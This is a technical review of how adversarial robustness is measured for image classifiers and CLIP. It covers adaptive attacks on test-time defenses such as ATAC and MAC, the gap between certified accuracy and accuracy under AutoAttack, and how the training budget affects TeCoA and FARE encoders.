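An adaptive attack targets the weakness of one defense. Its designers work out why ordinary attacks fail against that defense and change the attack accordingly. If part of the defense has no useful gradient, they replace that part with a smooth approximation or leave it out when computing gradients. If the defense is random, they average over many draws. If it tries to detect attacked images, they add a loss term to evade the detector. In each case, the attack must change the final output of the complete system.

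Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues made the general case for adaptive attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). According to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, they also briefly mention several models whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated and whose accuracy fell to almost zero under adaptive attacks. In one defense they examined, an extra log-softmax step had weakened the gradients.

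They also recommend measuring accuracy at increasingly large budgets. A working attack should eventually bring accuracy to zero, as in the test without a budget by Pintor and colleagues. For the models with denoisers, accuracy fell slowly and did not reach zero even at ε = 1, which indicates that the attack had failed.

A second sign of overestimated robustness is that a black-box attack beats the gradient attacks. The paper used a version of PGD that estimates the gradient from small changes in the loss. On an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, this version left 53% accuracy and normal PGD left 42%, as expected when the true gradient is informative. On the undefended ResNet-18 with a denoiser, however, the estimated gradient left 5% accuracy and the true gradient left 88%.

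### Testing CLIP without its defense

Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP takes a lot of computation and lowers clean accuracy, so many researchers leave the model unchanged and try to repair attacked images at test time. One such defense, test-time counterattack (TTC), from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, perturbs the incoming image to move its embedding as far as possible from where it started. Because the true label is unknown, TTC can push the embedding away from a suspicious position but not toward the right class.

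Researchers usually run PGD or AutoAttack against the original CLIP, then measure the defended system's accuracy on the resulting images. This is a transfer attack, because the attack gets no feedback from the defense. Undefended CLIP has almost no robust accuracy, so the attack quickly finds an image that fools it, without searching for one that would also fool the defended system.

*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li et al., 2025) reports an especially large improvement in average accuracy under AutoAttack, from 0.07% to 56.86% across 16 datasets at a budget of 1/255. The defense compares how far an image's embedding moves under weak and strong random noise, uses the difference to judge whether the image was attacked, and adjusts a counterattack accordingly. It then averages over several transformed copies.

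The paper defines an adversarial image as one that maximizes CLIP's own classification loss. If the AutoAttack images follow this definition, the 56.86% measures how often the defense repairs images that fool CLIP. It gives little evidence of how many images would fool the defense itself. An adaptive attack could also target the noise comparison by searching for an adversarial image whose embedding reacts to noise as a clean image's does.

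### A robust accuracy above the clean accuracy

*ATAC* proposes a defense that works on the image's embedding. It makes five altered copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. It then computes the difference between the original embedding and each copy's embedding. If the five differences point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity to their mean above 0.85, the defense treats the image as attacked and adds seven times the mean difference to the original embedding.

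On 13 datasets at 4/255, the defended model averaged 80.94% accuracy on PGD images and 60.20% on clean ones. The first figure can't be a robust accuracy, because the clean image is itself within the budget. The plus version of AutoAttack gave a similar result on six datasets, where accuracy was 60.23% on attacked images and 59.14% on clean ones. If AutoAttack had run on the defended model, its result could not have exceeded the clean accuracy.

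The paper explains most of the effect. An untargeted attack maximizes the loss of the correct label, so it moves the embedding directly away from the correct description. That movement contains information about the label. Small rotations partly undo the attack, which reveals the direction of the movement. The defense can then push the embedding back toward the correct description.

Overestimated robustness is easier to detect at large perturbation budgets. When the paper raised the PGD budget from 4/255 to 127.5/255, average accuracy on six datasets rose from 81.36% to 88.74%, although true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. A budget of 127.5/255 is also enough to turn every image the same grey, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, no deterministic classifier can have more than 10% robust accuracy, yet the paper measured 98.25% for the defended model.

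Accuracy fell sharply once the attack stopped using the correct label. On the same six datasets at 4/255, accuracy was 35.44% under a targeted attack, which pushes the image toward a chosen wrong class, and 37.51% under an attack that only moves the embedding as far as possible. Neither attack used knowledge of the defense.

The paper also includes two adaptive attacks. Both replace the defense's on/off threshold with a steep but smooth curve so that gradients can pass through it. The "Avoid" attack is designed to fool CLIP while keeping the five differences too scattered to trigger the correction. The "Lure" attack deliberately triggers the correction and maximizes the loss of the corrected embedding, so it finds images on which the correction goes wrong.

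Averaged over six datasets at 4/255, accuracy was 79.7% under ordinary PGD, 24.6% under Avoid and 7.7% under Lure. (These averages are calculated from the paper's figures for each dataset, and differ slightly from the averages it prints, which are 76.67%, 24.25% and 7.21%.) Two of the datasets also appear in the AutoAttack test. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 57.49% under AutoAttack and 5.83% under Lure. On DTD, a set of textures, it was 40.00% under AutoAttack and 3.33% under Lure.

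Avoid works less well because its two aims conflict. Raising the loss of the correct label makes the differences line up. Even the robust accuracy of 7.7%, which counts only images that survive both attacks, is probably too high because each attack took only ten steps. The results for individual datasets are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests samples of 240 images, so each result could be off by a few percentage points.

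The paper calls the remaining robustness nontrivial, but ATAC's lead over adversarially fine-tuned models has nearly vanished. On the same six datasets and at the same budget, the paper's robust accuracy figures for models fine-tuned on TinyImageNet average 6.8% for TeCoA and 7.6% for PMG-AFT. These figures come from ten-step PGD on the whole system, so the models' true robust accuracy may be lower still. ATAC's clean accuracy is higher, averaging 57.3% on these datasets against 34.1% for PMG-AFT.

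TTC did worse. Its average accuracy on the six datasets fell from 16.5% under PGD to 1.1% under the stronger of two adaptive attacks.

All these adaptive tests used a budget of 4/255. The same defenses must be at least as robust at 2/255 and could be considerably more robust, but measuring the difference would require an adaptive attack at that budget.

### A defense with several views of the image

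*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) extends TTC in a defense called MAC. MAC makes a randomly altered copy of the input image and runs a four-step counterattack on both versions. The strength of each counterattack depends on how far the embedding moves when MAC alters that version again. MAC then averages CLIP's classification scores for the two results.

Kim and Um compared MAC with TTC and two other test-time defenses: R-TPT, which adjusts the text descriptions for each image, and MTA, which combines the embeddings of many altered copies of the image. The table shows average robust accuracy on ten datasets at 4/255. DI²-FGSM is a gradient attack that randomly resizes the image at some steps.

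| Defense | AutoAttack | DI²-FGSM | Adaptive attack on MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 43.4% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| MTA | 32.5% | 14.5% | 29.8% |
| TTC | 8.4% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| MAC | 47.4% | 21.3% | 17.5% |

The adaptive attack runs the MAC defense at every step and maximizes the loss of its final, averaged prediction. Gradients through the counterattack are hard to compute, so the attack computes them as if the defense returned the image unchanged. The same shortcut worked very well on the denoiser, which leaves the image almost unchanged. The approximation is much rougher for MAC, whose counterattack can move each pixel value by up to 8/255, twice the attacker's budget. A better approximation might well lower the 17.5% further.

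The last column is not a valid ranking of the four defenses, because Kim and Um designed the attack for MAC, and for the other three defenses it is just another transfer attack. They point out that MAC stays ahead of TTC even under this attack, but by the same reasoning, R-TPT and MTA would both be far more robust than MAC. The table doesn't support that conclusion either, because neither was tested against an attack designed for it.

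MAC was also slightly more accurate under AutoAttack (47.4%) than under 100-step PGD (45.2%). AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against CLIP itself, but it may not be when a different system classifies the images.

### What can an unaware attacker justify?

The usual reason for attacking only the original CLIP is that its weights are public, so an attacker can download them and use them to prepare adversarial images. The attacker may not know what a particular user does to an image before classifying it. Under this assumption, a transfer attack is the right test because it measures how well the defended system handles images made for the public model.

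This supports a claim about accuracy under a particular transfer attack, but not about robust accuracy, which depends on whether any adversarial image exists within the budget. The assumption is also less likely to hold once a defense is published. For example, the code for MAC is public, so an attacker who only suspects that a system uses it can prepare images against it.

AutoAttack alone doesn't provide enough evidence even for the narrower claim that a defense protects against attackers who don't know about it. DI²-FGSM is not designed around MAC either, yet it reduced MAC's accuracy to 21.3%, less than four points above its accuracy under the adaptive attack. It also roughly halved the accuracies of R-TPT and MTA, probably because these defenses rely on altered copies of the image, and an attack that survives random resizing is harder to undo with such copies. The targeted attack had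 a similar effect on ATAC. A fair test against unaware attackers would therefore use several transfer attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail on it.

In some evaluations, the defender also has information that the attacker lacks. Deng and colleagues criticize TTC for using two counterattack steps at a budget of 1/255 and five at 4/255. A real defender wouldn't know the attacker's budget and would have to choose one number of steps for both.

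### What RobustBench excludes

RobustBench publishes rankings of robust classifiers, with AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce and colleagues limit it to models on which that test has a reasonable chance of working. They exclude three kinds of defense:

- Models whose gradients are zero over most of the input space, for instance because they round the pixel values. Gradient attacks can't move on such models, and black-box attacks are usually weaker.
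- Models that give random outputs.
- Models that run an optimization while classifying an image, because computing gradients through the optimization is difficult or very slow.

Researchers can still evaluate such defenses, but each one needs its own attack, which is hard to standardize. The second rule excludes the random ensembles with denoisers. The second and third rules both exclude TTC and MAC, which start from random noise and optimize a counterattack for every image. Their AutoAttack figures are therefore not comparable with those on the leaderboard, even at the same budget.

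The rules don't exclude every problematic model. A single model with a denoiser could be admitted because it gives the same output every time, has nonzero gradients and runs no optimization. Detecting the problem would then depend on the flag for models on which Square Attack beats the gradient attacks. ATAC, which uses fixed flips and rotations, also seems to meet the rules. But RobustBench would test the complete system, so the measured robust accuracy couldn't exceed the system's clean accuracy.

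RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks, adaptive or not. If a submitted evaluation gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard lists that figure as the best known for the model.

### Would a stronger suite help?

Most alternatives to AutoAttack are designed to search the same model better or faster, but on ordinary adversarially trained models they have little left to gain. The rescaled cross-entropy attack by Yu and colleagues, for instance, usually comes within half a point of AutoAttack in a fraction of the time. The overestimates in the tests above are far larger, and adding more standard attacks doesn't necessarily remove them. *ATAC* used the larger plus version of AutoAttack, and the result was still 60.23% because every attack in it targeted the wrong system.

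Switching to a different black-box attack doesn't reliably fix the overestimate either. On the random ensemble of ResNet-18 models with denoisers, PGD with estimated gradients left 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten points less than Square Attack but 61 points more than the attack that bypasses the denoiser. On the single vision transformer with a denoiser, tested on ImageNet, Square Attack was much stronger, leaving 21% accuracy compared with 62% for PGD with estimated gradients.

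The attacks that exposed these defenses needed surprisingly little computation:

| Defense | Standard test | Stronger test | Cost of the stronger test per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 20.4%, Square Attack | 8.0%, longer Square Attack | Up to 100,000 queries instead of 5,000 |
| Random ensemble with denoisers | 70%, AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack | 3%, bypassing the denoiser | 50 gradient steps |
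| ATAC | 79.7%, PGD on CLIP | 7.7%, Lure | 10 gradient steps, about 0.65 seconds |

The longer random search lowered measured robust accuracy by about 12 points with twenty times the computation. The two adaptive attacks lowered it by 67 and 72 points with 50 steps or fewer. For comparison, the two gradient attacks in the rand version compute 4,000 gradients for each image on which both fail.

An adaptive attack requires a person to understand the defense, find the part that blocks ordinary attacks and write a new loss or gradient for it, so the quality of the result depends on that person's judgment. A researcher who had tried only Avoid on ATAC would have reported 24.6%, three times the figure under Lure, and could truthfully have called it the result of an adaptive attack. A defense that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against another, and only a proof can rule that out.

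## How close can an attack-based figure be to the true robust accuracy?

On some small networks built for verification, accuracy under attack is within about a tenth of a percentage point of the true robust accuracy. Nobody knows how close the two are on ordinary adversarially trained networks, because verifiers can prove almost nothing about those networks.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no image in the box changes the label. Once an attack and a verifier have both run, each test image is misclassified, proved robust or undecided. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. These two figures differ by the share of undecided images, so accuracy under attack can overstate the true robust accuracy by at most that share.

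Croce and Hein report a narrow gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for an MNIST model that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2020 to make its robustness provable. At ε = 0.3, the two figures are 93.32% and 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images are neither certified as robust nor successfully attacked. Zhang and colleagues had reported 96.38% under attack, which must have been between 2.4 and 3.1 points too high. Of AutoAttack's four components, only Square Attack, with 93.97%, came close to the result of the full suite. Accuracy was 94.88% under targeted APGD, 95.32% under APGD on cross-entropy and 96.84% under targeted FAB.

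### Interval bounds on a two-layer network

Of the methods for proving robustness, interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the perturbation budget and computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive, the image is robust.

Consider an invented network with two pixel values. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to them, measured in steps of 1/255, so that each runs from −2 to 2 at a budget of 2/255. The first layer computes

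a = ReLU(d₁ + d₂) and b = ReLU(d₁ − d₂)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer computes the margin, 5 − a − b.

At 2/255, both d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ range from −4 to 4, so a and b range from 0 to 4. IBP allows both to be 4 at once, which gives a lowest margin of 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. But a is 4 only if both pixel values rise by 2, and b is then 0. The true lowest margin is 1, so the image is robust, but IBP fails to prove it.

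| Budget | Range of a and b | Lowest margin according to IBP | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2/255 | 0 to 4 | −3 | 1 |
| 3/255 | 0 to 6 | −7 | −1 |

Interval bound propagation (IBP) proves robustness at 1/255, while the true limit is 2.5/255. The gap between its bound and the true minimum grows with ε, from 2 to 4 to 6. In larger networks, increasing ε also causes the ranges of more ReLU units to include zero. A unit is linear if its range lies entirely above or below zero, but if the range includes zero, the verifier can't determine whether the unit is on or off.

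Depth makes the bounds looser because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Suppose a layer turns two numbers u and v into u + v and u − v, and the next layer does the same with the results. The output is 2u and 2v, so the true ranges double. IBP treats the two intermediate numbers as independent and makes the ranges four times as wide. After six such layers its ranges are eight times too wide, and after twenty, about a thousand times. For a single linear layer, IBP is exact and gives the ε·g of the linear example.

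### Splitting the problem into cases

A verifier can get tighter bounds by keeping track of how the units depend on the pixels. CROWN and related methods enclose each undecided ReLU between straight lines. For an input z between −4 and 4, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 4)/2. Adding the lines for a and b gives

(d₁ + d₂ + 4)/2 + (d₁ − d₂ + 4)/2 = d₁ + 4

which is at most 6. The lowest margin is therefore at least −1. This is better than IBP's −3 but still doesn't prove that the image is robust.

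Branch-and-bound verifiers split the problem according to whether an undecided unit is on or off, and bound each case separately. Three cases are enough here:

| Case | Margin | Lowest value at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| First unit off | 5 − b | 1 |
| First unit on, second off | 5 − a | 1 |
| Both units on | 5 − 2d₁ | 1 |

The margin is positive in every case, so the image is robust. At 3/255, the same procedure would find an adversarial example at d₁ = d₂ = 3, where the margin is −1. With unlimited time, branch-and-bound determines whether each image is robust. But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided units can require more than a billion cases.

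In practice, researchers set a time limit on verification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* first discards the images that the network misclassifies or AutoAttack breaks. It then tries IBP, two versions of CROWN and branch-and-bound, moving to a slower method only when the faster one fails. Each image gets at most 1,000 seconds, 400 of them for branch-and-bound. An image that exceeds the limit doesn't count towards certified accuracy, even if it is robust.

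### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by including these bounds in the training loss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) trains on the worst-case loss that IBP computes. This gives tight bounds but lowers clean accuracy, so most later methods combine IBP with adversarial images:

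- CROWN-IBP stays with bounds alone but tightens those of the last layer with straight lines.
- SABR, from *Certified Training* (2022), runs IBP only on a smaller box around an adversarial image.
- TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. STAPS adds SABR's smaller box.
- MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), minimizes (1 − α) times the loss on an adversarial image plus α times the IBP loss. CC-IBP mixes the margins in the same way before it computes the loss.
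- IBP-R, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, introduced, adds a penalty to adversarial training that keeps the verifier's approximation close to the real network.
- CC-Dist and AD-CERT also learn from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. CC-Dist imitates the teacher's internal features, and AD-CERT imitates its class probabilities.

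The table compares all of these methods on the same type of seven-layer network. The first six rows come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that retrains earlier methods under equal conditions. (This is Yuhao Mao, not the Mao who proposed TeCoA.) The next three come from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and the last from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which introduced AD-CERT in 2026. "PGD + B&B" means PGD combined with adversarial examples from a branch-and-bound verifier. Gaps are in percentage points.

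| Method | Clean | Certified | Under attack | Attack | Gap at 2/255 | Gap at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | PGD + B&B | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 57.28% | PGD + B&B | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | PGD + B&B | 1.95 | 0.77 |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 62.62% | PGD + B&B | 1.35 | 0.44 |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 66.09% | PGD + B&B | 1.88 | 0.43 |
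| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | PGD + B&B | 3.28 | 0.61 |
| IBP-R | 79.55% | 60.84% | 67.53% | AutoAttack | 6.69 | – |
| CC-IBP | 79.83% | 63.51% | 69.03% | AutoAttack | 5.52 | 1.17 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 70.62% | AutoAttack | 6.19 | 1.35 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | AutoAttack | 3.31 | 0.85 |

Some of these networks are provably more robust than others. The MTL-IBP network is robust on at least 64.41% of the images and the IBP network on at most 56.10%, so no better attack or verifier could reverse their order. AD-CERT and CC-Dist cannot be ranked in this way because their ranges overlap. AD-CERT has the higher certified accuracy, but CC-Dist has the higher accuracy under attack.

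The gaps are wider in the AutoAttack rows, but AutoAttack is probably not the main reason. Mao and colleagues describe their own attack as only slightly stronger than AutoAttack on such networks. The training runs and verifiers also differ. When *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* retrained SABR, certified accuracy was almost the same as in *CTBENCH* (63.54%), but clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher and accuracy under attack was 2.7 points higher.

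The verifier and training details can matter even more. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* retrained CC-Dist with a different teacher and verifier. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.97%, close to the figure in the table, but certified accuracy was 59.80%, which widened the gap to about ten points.

### Is the attack or the verifier responsible for the gap?

We can't tell from the gap alone whether the attack missed adversarial examples or the verifier failed to find proofs. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) distinguishes these cases on a small CIFAR-10 network built for verification. It uses a nearly exact verifier, which represents the on/off state of each ReLU as an integer variable.

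At 2/255, this network had an accuracy of 51.77% under PGD, and an earlier verifier had certified 46.41%. The new verifier showed that the true robust accuracy was between 49.80% and 50.16%. The PGD figure was therefore at least 1.6 points too high, and the earlier certified figure was at least 3.4 points too low. On an MNIST network at ε = 0.2, the new verifier found the exact robust accuracy, 89.32%, which was about one point below the 90.46% under PGD.

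These are results for PGD in 2017, and AutoAttack might well have missed fewer images.

### Why are the gaps smaller at 8/255?

In the table, almost every gap is smaller at 8/255 than at 2/255, although a larger box is harder to verify. For AD-CERT, the undecided images fall from 3.31% to 0.85% of the test set, and from 4.8% to 2.3% of the images that survive AutoAttack.

The networks differ because researchers train a separate one for each budget. In AD-CERT, the IBP loss has a weight of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. The smaller box in the original SABR has 10% of the full radius at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255. Training at 8/255 therefore favors tight bounds much more strongly. This greatly reduces clean accuracy, which for AD-CERT falls from 79.21% at 2/255 to 53.69% at 8/255.

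Networks trained with IBP alone support this explanation. Their gap is tiny at both budgets, and slightly smaller at 2/255. Mao and colleagues also measured how closely the IBP bounds match the best possible bounds on a linear approximation of each network, and found a much closer match in networks trained for larger budgets. At small budgets, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest IBP bounds, so their proofs relied on branch-and-bound.

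This also affects running time. Certifying the AD-CERT network took about three days at 2/255, ten times as long as training it, and about ten hours at 8/255. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), which studies networks with two-valued weights and activations, found the opposite for a fixed network, which took longer to verify as the budget grew.

### Adversarially trained networks

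Verifiers can certify very few images on networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with PGD at 2/255 and measured 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their verifier certified none of the first ten images, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* certified six of 500 images (1.2%) on a similar network, although accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.26%.

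The true robust accuracy of such a network could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%. It is probably much closer to the upper end, since failing to prove robustness in ten or fifteen minutes is weak evidence that an adversarial example exists. But nobody has proven a useful limit on AutoAttack's error for these networks.

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the images that PGD finds but does nothing to keep the verifier's ranges narrow. More ReLUs therefore remain undecided, which leaves the verifier with far more cases to check. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues compared a network trained with EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training, with one trained with IBP. About three times as many units switched on or off within the box in the EDAC network.

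The change from one kind of network to the other is gradual. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* varied the weight of the IBP loss on TinyImageNet at 1/255. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then dropped sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

Better verifiers can supply some of the missing proofs on smaller networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces a verifier that certified 49.0% on a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, one point below the upper bound of 50.0%. On a larger network with an upper bound of 65.0%, it certified 54.5%, compared with 47.5% and 49.0% for two earlier verifiers. At least 5.5 points of the gap left by the better earlier verifier were therefore missing proofs. The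 remaining 10.5 points could be further missing proofs, adversarial examples that the attacks missed, or both.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) certifies more than three times as many images as two earlier branch-and-bound verifiers on two small adversarially trained networks. Its perturbation budget limits the L2 distance (the straight-line distance between images), so the result doesn't directly narrow the gap for the L∞ budgets used here.

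### CLIP is much larger

The networks in verification research are much smaller than CLIP. Those in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) have between 0.17 and 1.05 million parameters, while CLIP's ViT-B image encoder has nearly 90 million. CLIP's input images also have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images. Fixing the on/off state of each unit makes a ReLU network linear, but it would not make CLIP's encoder linear, because the attention layers multiply computed values together.

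Certified accuracy is low even on tasks far easier than CLIP's. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist has a clean accuracy of 28.62%. At a budget of only 1/255, its accuracy is 18.35% under AutoAttack, and its certified accuracy is 14.12%. Researchers therefore report only upper bounds on robust accuracy for fine-tuned CLIP models.

Randomized smoothing scales to larger models. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from the votes. But the guarantee holds only with high probability and is strongest for L2 perturbations. It also applies to the voting system rather than the original classifier, so it gives no lower bound on the original classifier's robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 2/255.

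### Do the narrow gaps carry over to other models?

The 3.31-point gap means that AutoAttack overestimates the robust accuracy of one AD-CERT network by at most that much. It is much weaker evidence about AutoAttack's accuracy on other types of model, because the training that makes a network easy to verify also makes it easier to attack. Fewer units switch on and off inside the box, so the loss is smoother and the gradient is a better guide. Mao and colleagues note that, in certified training, a weak one-step attack works about as well as a stronger one. An accurate result on such a smooth, deterministic network is no evidence that AutoAttack is accurate on defenses like the random ensembles with denoisers.

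A gradient attack can rank a less robust network above a more robust one, even when both have been verified. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, training with larger perturbations raised the accuracy the verifier could prove at the smallest test budget but lowered accuracy under PGD.

Another reason for caution with CLIP is that many evaluations of it use only two untargeted attacks, a less thorough test than the one used to find the small gaps on CIFAR-10.

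## How does the training budget change the robust accuracy measured at 2/255?

When a model is trained on larger perturbations, attacks flip fewer of its correct predictions, but it also misclassifies more clean images. Robust accuracy at 2/255 depends on both effects, so the training budget that maximizes it can be larger than 2/255. When Schlarmann and colleagues raised the training budget for CLIP from 2/255 to 4/255, robust accuracy at 2/255 fell from 43.6% to 42.3% for TeCoA but rose from 43.1% to 45.9% for FARE.

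### What a larger training budget costs

In the linear example, the worst perturbation lowers the margin from m to m − ε·g. Adversarial training favors a large m − ε·g, where ε is the training budget. Raising m or lowering g increases this value, and lowering g increases it more when ε is larger.

Suppose a classifier can use two cues in separate parts of an image. A fine texture adds 0.06 to the margin through weights with an L1 norm of 6. The object's outline adds 0.02 through weights with an L1 norm of 1. The table shows what each cue still contributes after the worst perturbation.

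| Budget | Texture | Outline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| 2/255 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 4/255 | −0.034 | 0.004 |

A model trained at a budget of 2/255 learns to use both outline and texture, because texture still helps at that budget. At 4/255, the adversary can alter the texture enough to mislead the model, so the model learns to ignore texture and misclassifies clean images whose outline is unclear. However, at an evaluation budget of 2/255, this outline-only model loses 39% of its margin, compared with 69% for the model that uses both cues.

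The model with both cues still has the larger worst-case margin at 2/255 (0.025 compared with 0.012), so matching the two budgets is best in this example. Matching should also be best whenever training solves the min-max problem for the evaluation budget. In practice training doesn't fully solve it, because the short PGD run used in training is weaker than the attack used in the test, training may stop early, and margins tend to be smaller on test images than on training images. A model trained at 2/255 therefore has many test images with boundary distances just under 2/255. A larger training budget can increase some of these distances past 2/255, but this raises robust accuracy only if the gain is larger than the loss in clean accuracy.

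### TeCoA and FARE at two training budgets

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder on ImageNet for two epochs, using ten PGD steps per image. The four models differ only in their loss and training budget. They were tested on 1,000 images per dataset using APGD, with 100 iterations on the cross-entropy loss and 100 on the targeted DLR loss. The table shows averages over 13 datasets not used for fine-tuning.

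| Model | Training budget | Clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Doubling the training budget lowered robust accuracy at 2/255 for TeCoA but raised it for FARE. Clean accuracy fell by almost six points for both methods. The drop from clean to robust accuracy shrank by less than that for TeCoA, from 16.4 to 11.9 points, and by more for FARE, from 23.9 to 15.2 points. At an evaluation budget of 4/255, both methods had higher robust accuracy with the larger training budget.

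The differences at 2/255 are small but consistent. The TeCoA model trained at 2/255 was more robust than the one trained at 4/255 on 11 of the 13 datasets, while for FARE the model trained at 4/255 was more robust on 11. On ImageNet, which is not in the averages, the larger training budget also lowered TeCoA's robust accuracy at 2/255, from 62.3% to 60.6%, and raised FARE's, from 46.1% to 52.4%.

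PCAM, a two-class set of microscope images, distorts the averages over the 13 datasets. All four models have a clean accuracy of about 50% on it, no better than guessing. The FARE model trained at 4/255 has a robust accuracy of 50.2% at both evaluation budgets, as it would if it gave every image the same label, which would make it robust to any attack but useless as a classifier. Without PCAM, TeCoA's loss from the larger training budget grows from 1.3 to 2.1 points at 2/255, and FARE's gain shrinks from 2.8 to about 2.4. FARE's narrow lead over TeCoA at 4/255, with both trained at that budget, also disappears, and both have a robust accuracy of about 31%.

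### Why does FARE benefit from the larger budget?

TeCoA's training directly adjusts the boundaries between ImageNet's classes. FARE's loss is the squared distance from the original CLIP's vector, so it penalizes a shift only by its size, whether or not the shift brings the image closer to a wrong description.

A small shift protects the label. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity to any description can change by at most twice the length of the shift, divided by the length of the original vector. FARE has no term that requires shifts to be small enough to keep the label, but a larger training budget may push them to be that small.

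Measurements on 500 ImageNet images, attacked at 4/255, fit this explanation. The table shows the average squared distance from the original CLIP's vector for the clean image.

| Model | Training budget | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

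With the larger training budget, FARE moves clean images farther from their original vectors but keeps attacked images closer to them. TeCoA moves both farther away, but this is weak evidence about its robustness because its loss isn't designed to preserve the original vectors. The paper doesn't report these distances at 2/255, where the larger training budget may help FARE less.

Another possible explanation is that FARE's training stopped too early. In a trial with the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder and a training budget of 4/255, increasing the learning rate tenfold raised FARE's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 from 29.6% to 34.2%, so the lower rate had not achieved all the robustness available at that budget. Clean accuracy on ImageNet also rose slightly, but Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate because it gave higher clean accuracy on the other datasets. If FARE was also undertrained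 at 2/255, the larger budget may simply have compensated for this. TeCoA used the same low rate, so undertraining could explain the difference between the methods only if TeCoA's loss converges faster. Training FARE for longer at 2/255 would test this explanation directly.

The results cover only two training budgets, so they don't show which budget is best. For FARE, it could be 3/255 or even more than 4/255. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) extended FARE to larger CLIP encoders and used 2/255 for both training and evaluation. If the ViT-L/14 result also holds for these encoders, a larger training budget would have made them more robust at 2/255 but less accurate on clean images.

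### The same encoders in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

The best training budget also depends on the system that uses the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues put the four encoders into LLaVA and into OpenFlamingo, another model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest of either system. The table shows average scores on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. (The captioning scores measure similarity to reference captions and can exceed 100, so the averages are not percentages.)

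| System | Encoder | Training budget | Clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| LLaVA | TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA | FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| LLaVA | FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| OpenFlamingo | TeCoA | 2/255 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| OpenFlamingo | TeCoA | 4/255 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| OpenFlamingo | FARE | 2/255 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
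| OpenFlamingo | FARE | 4/255 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

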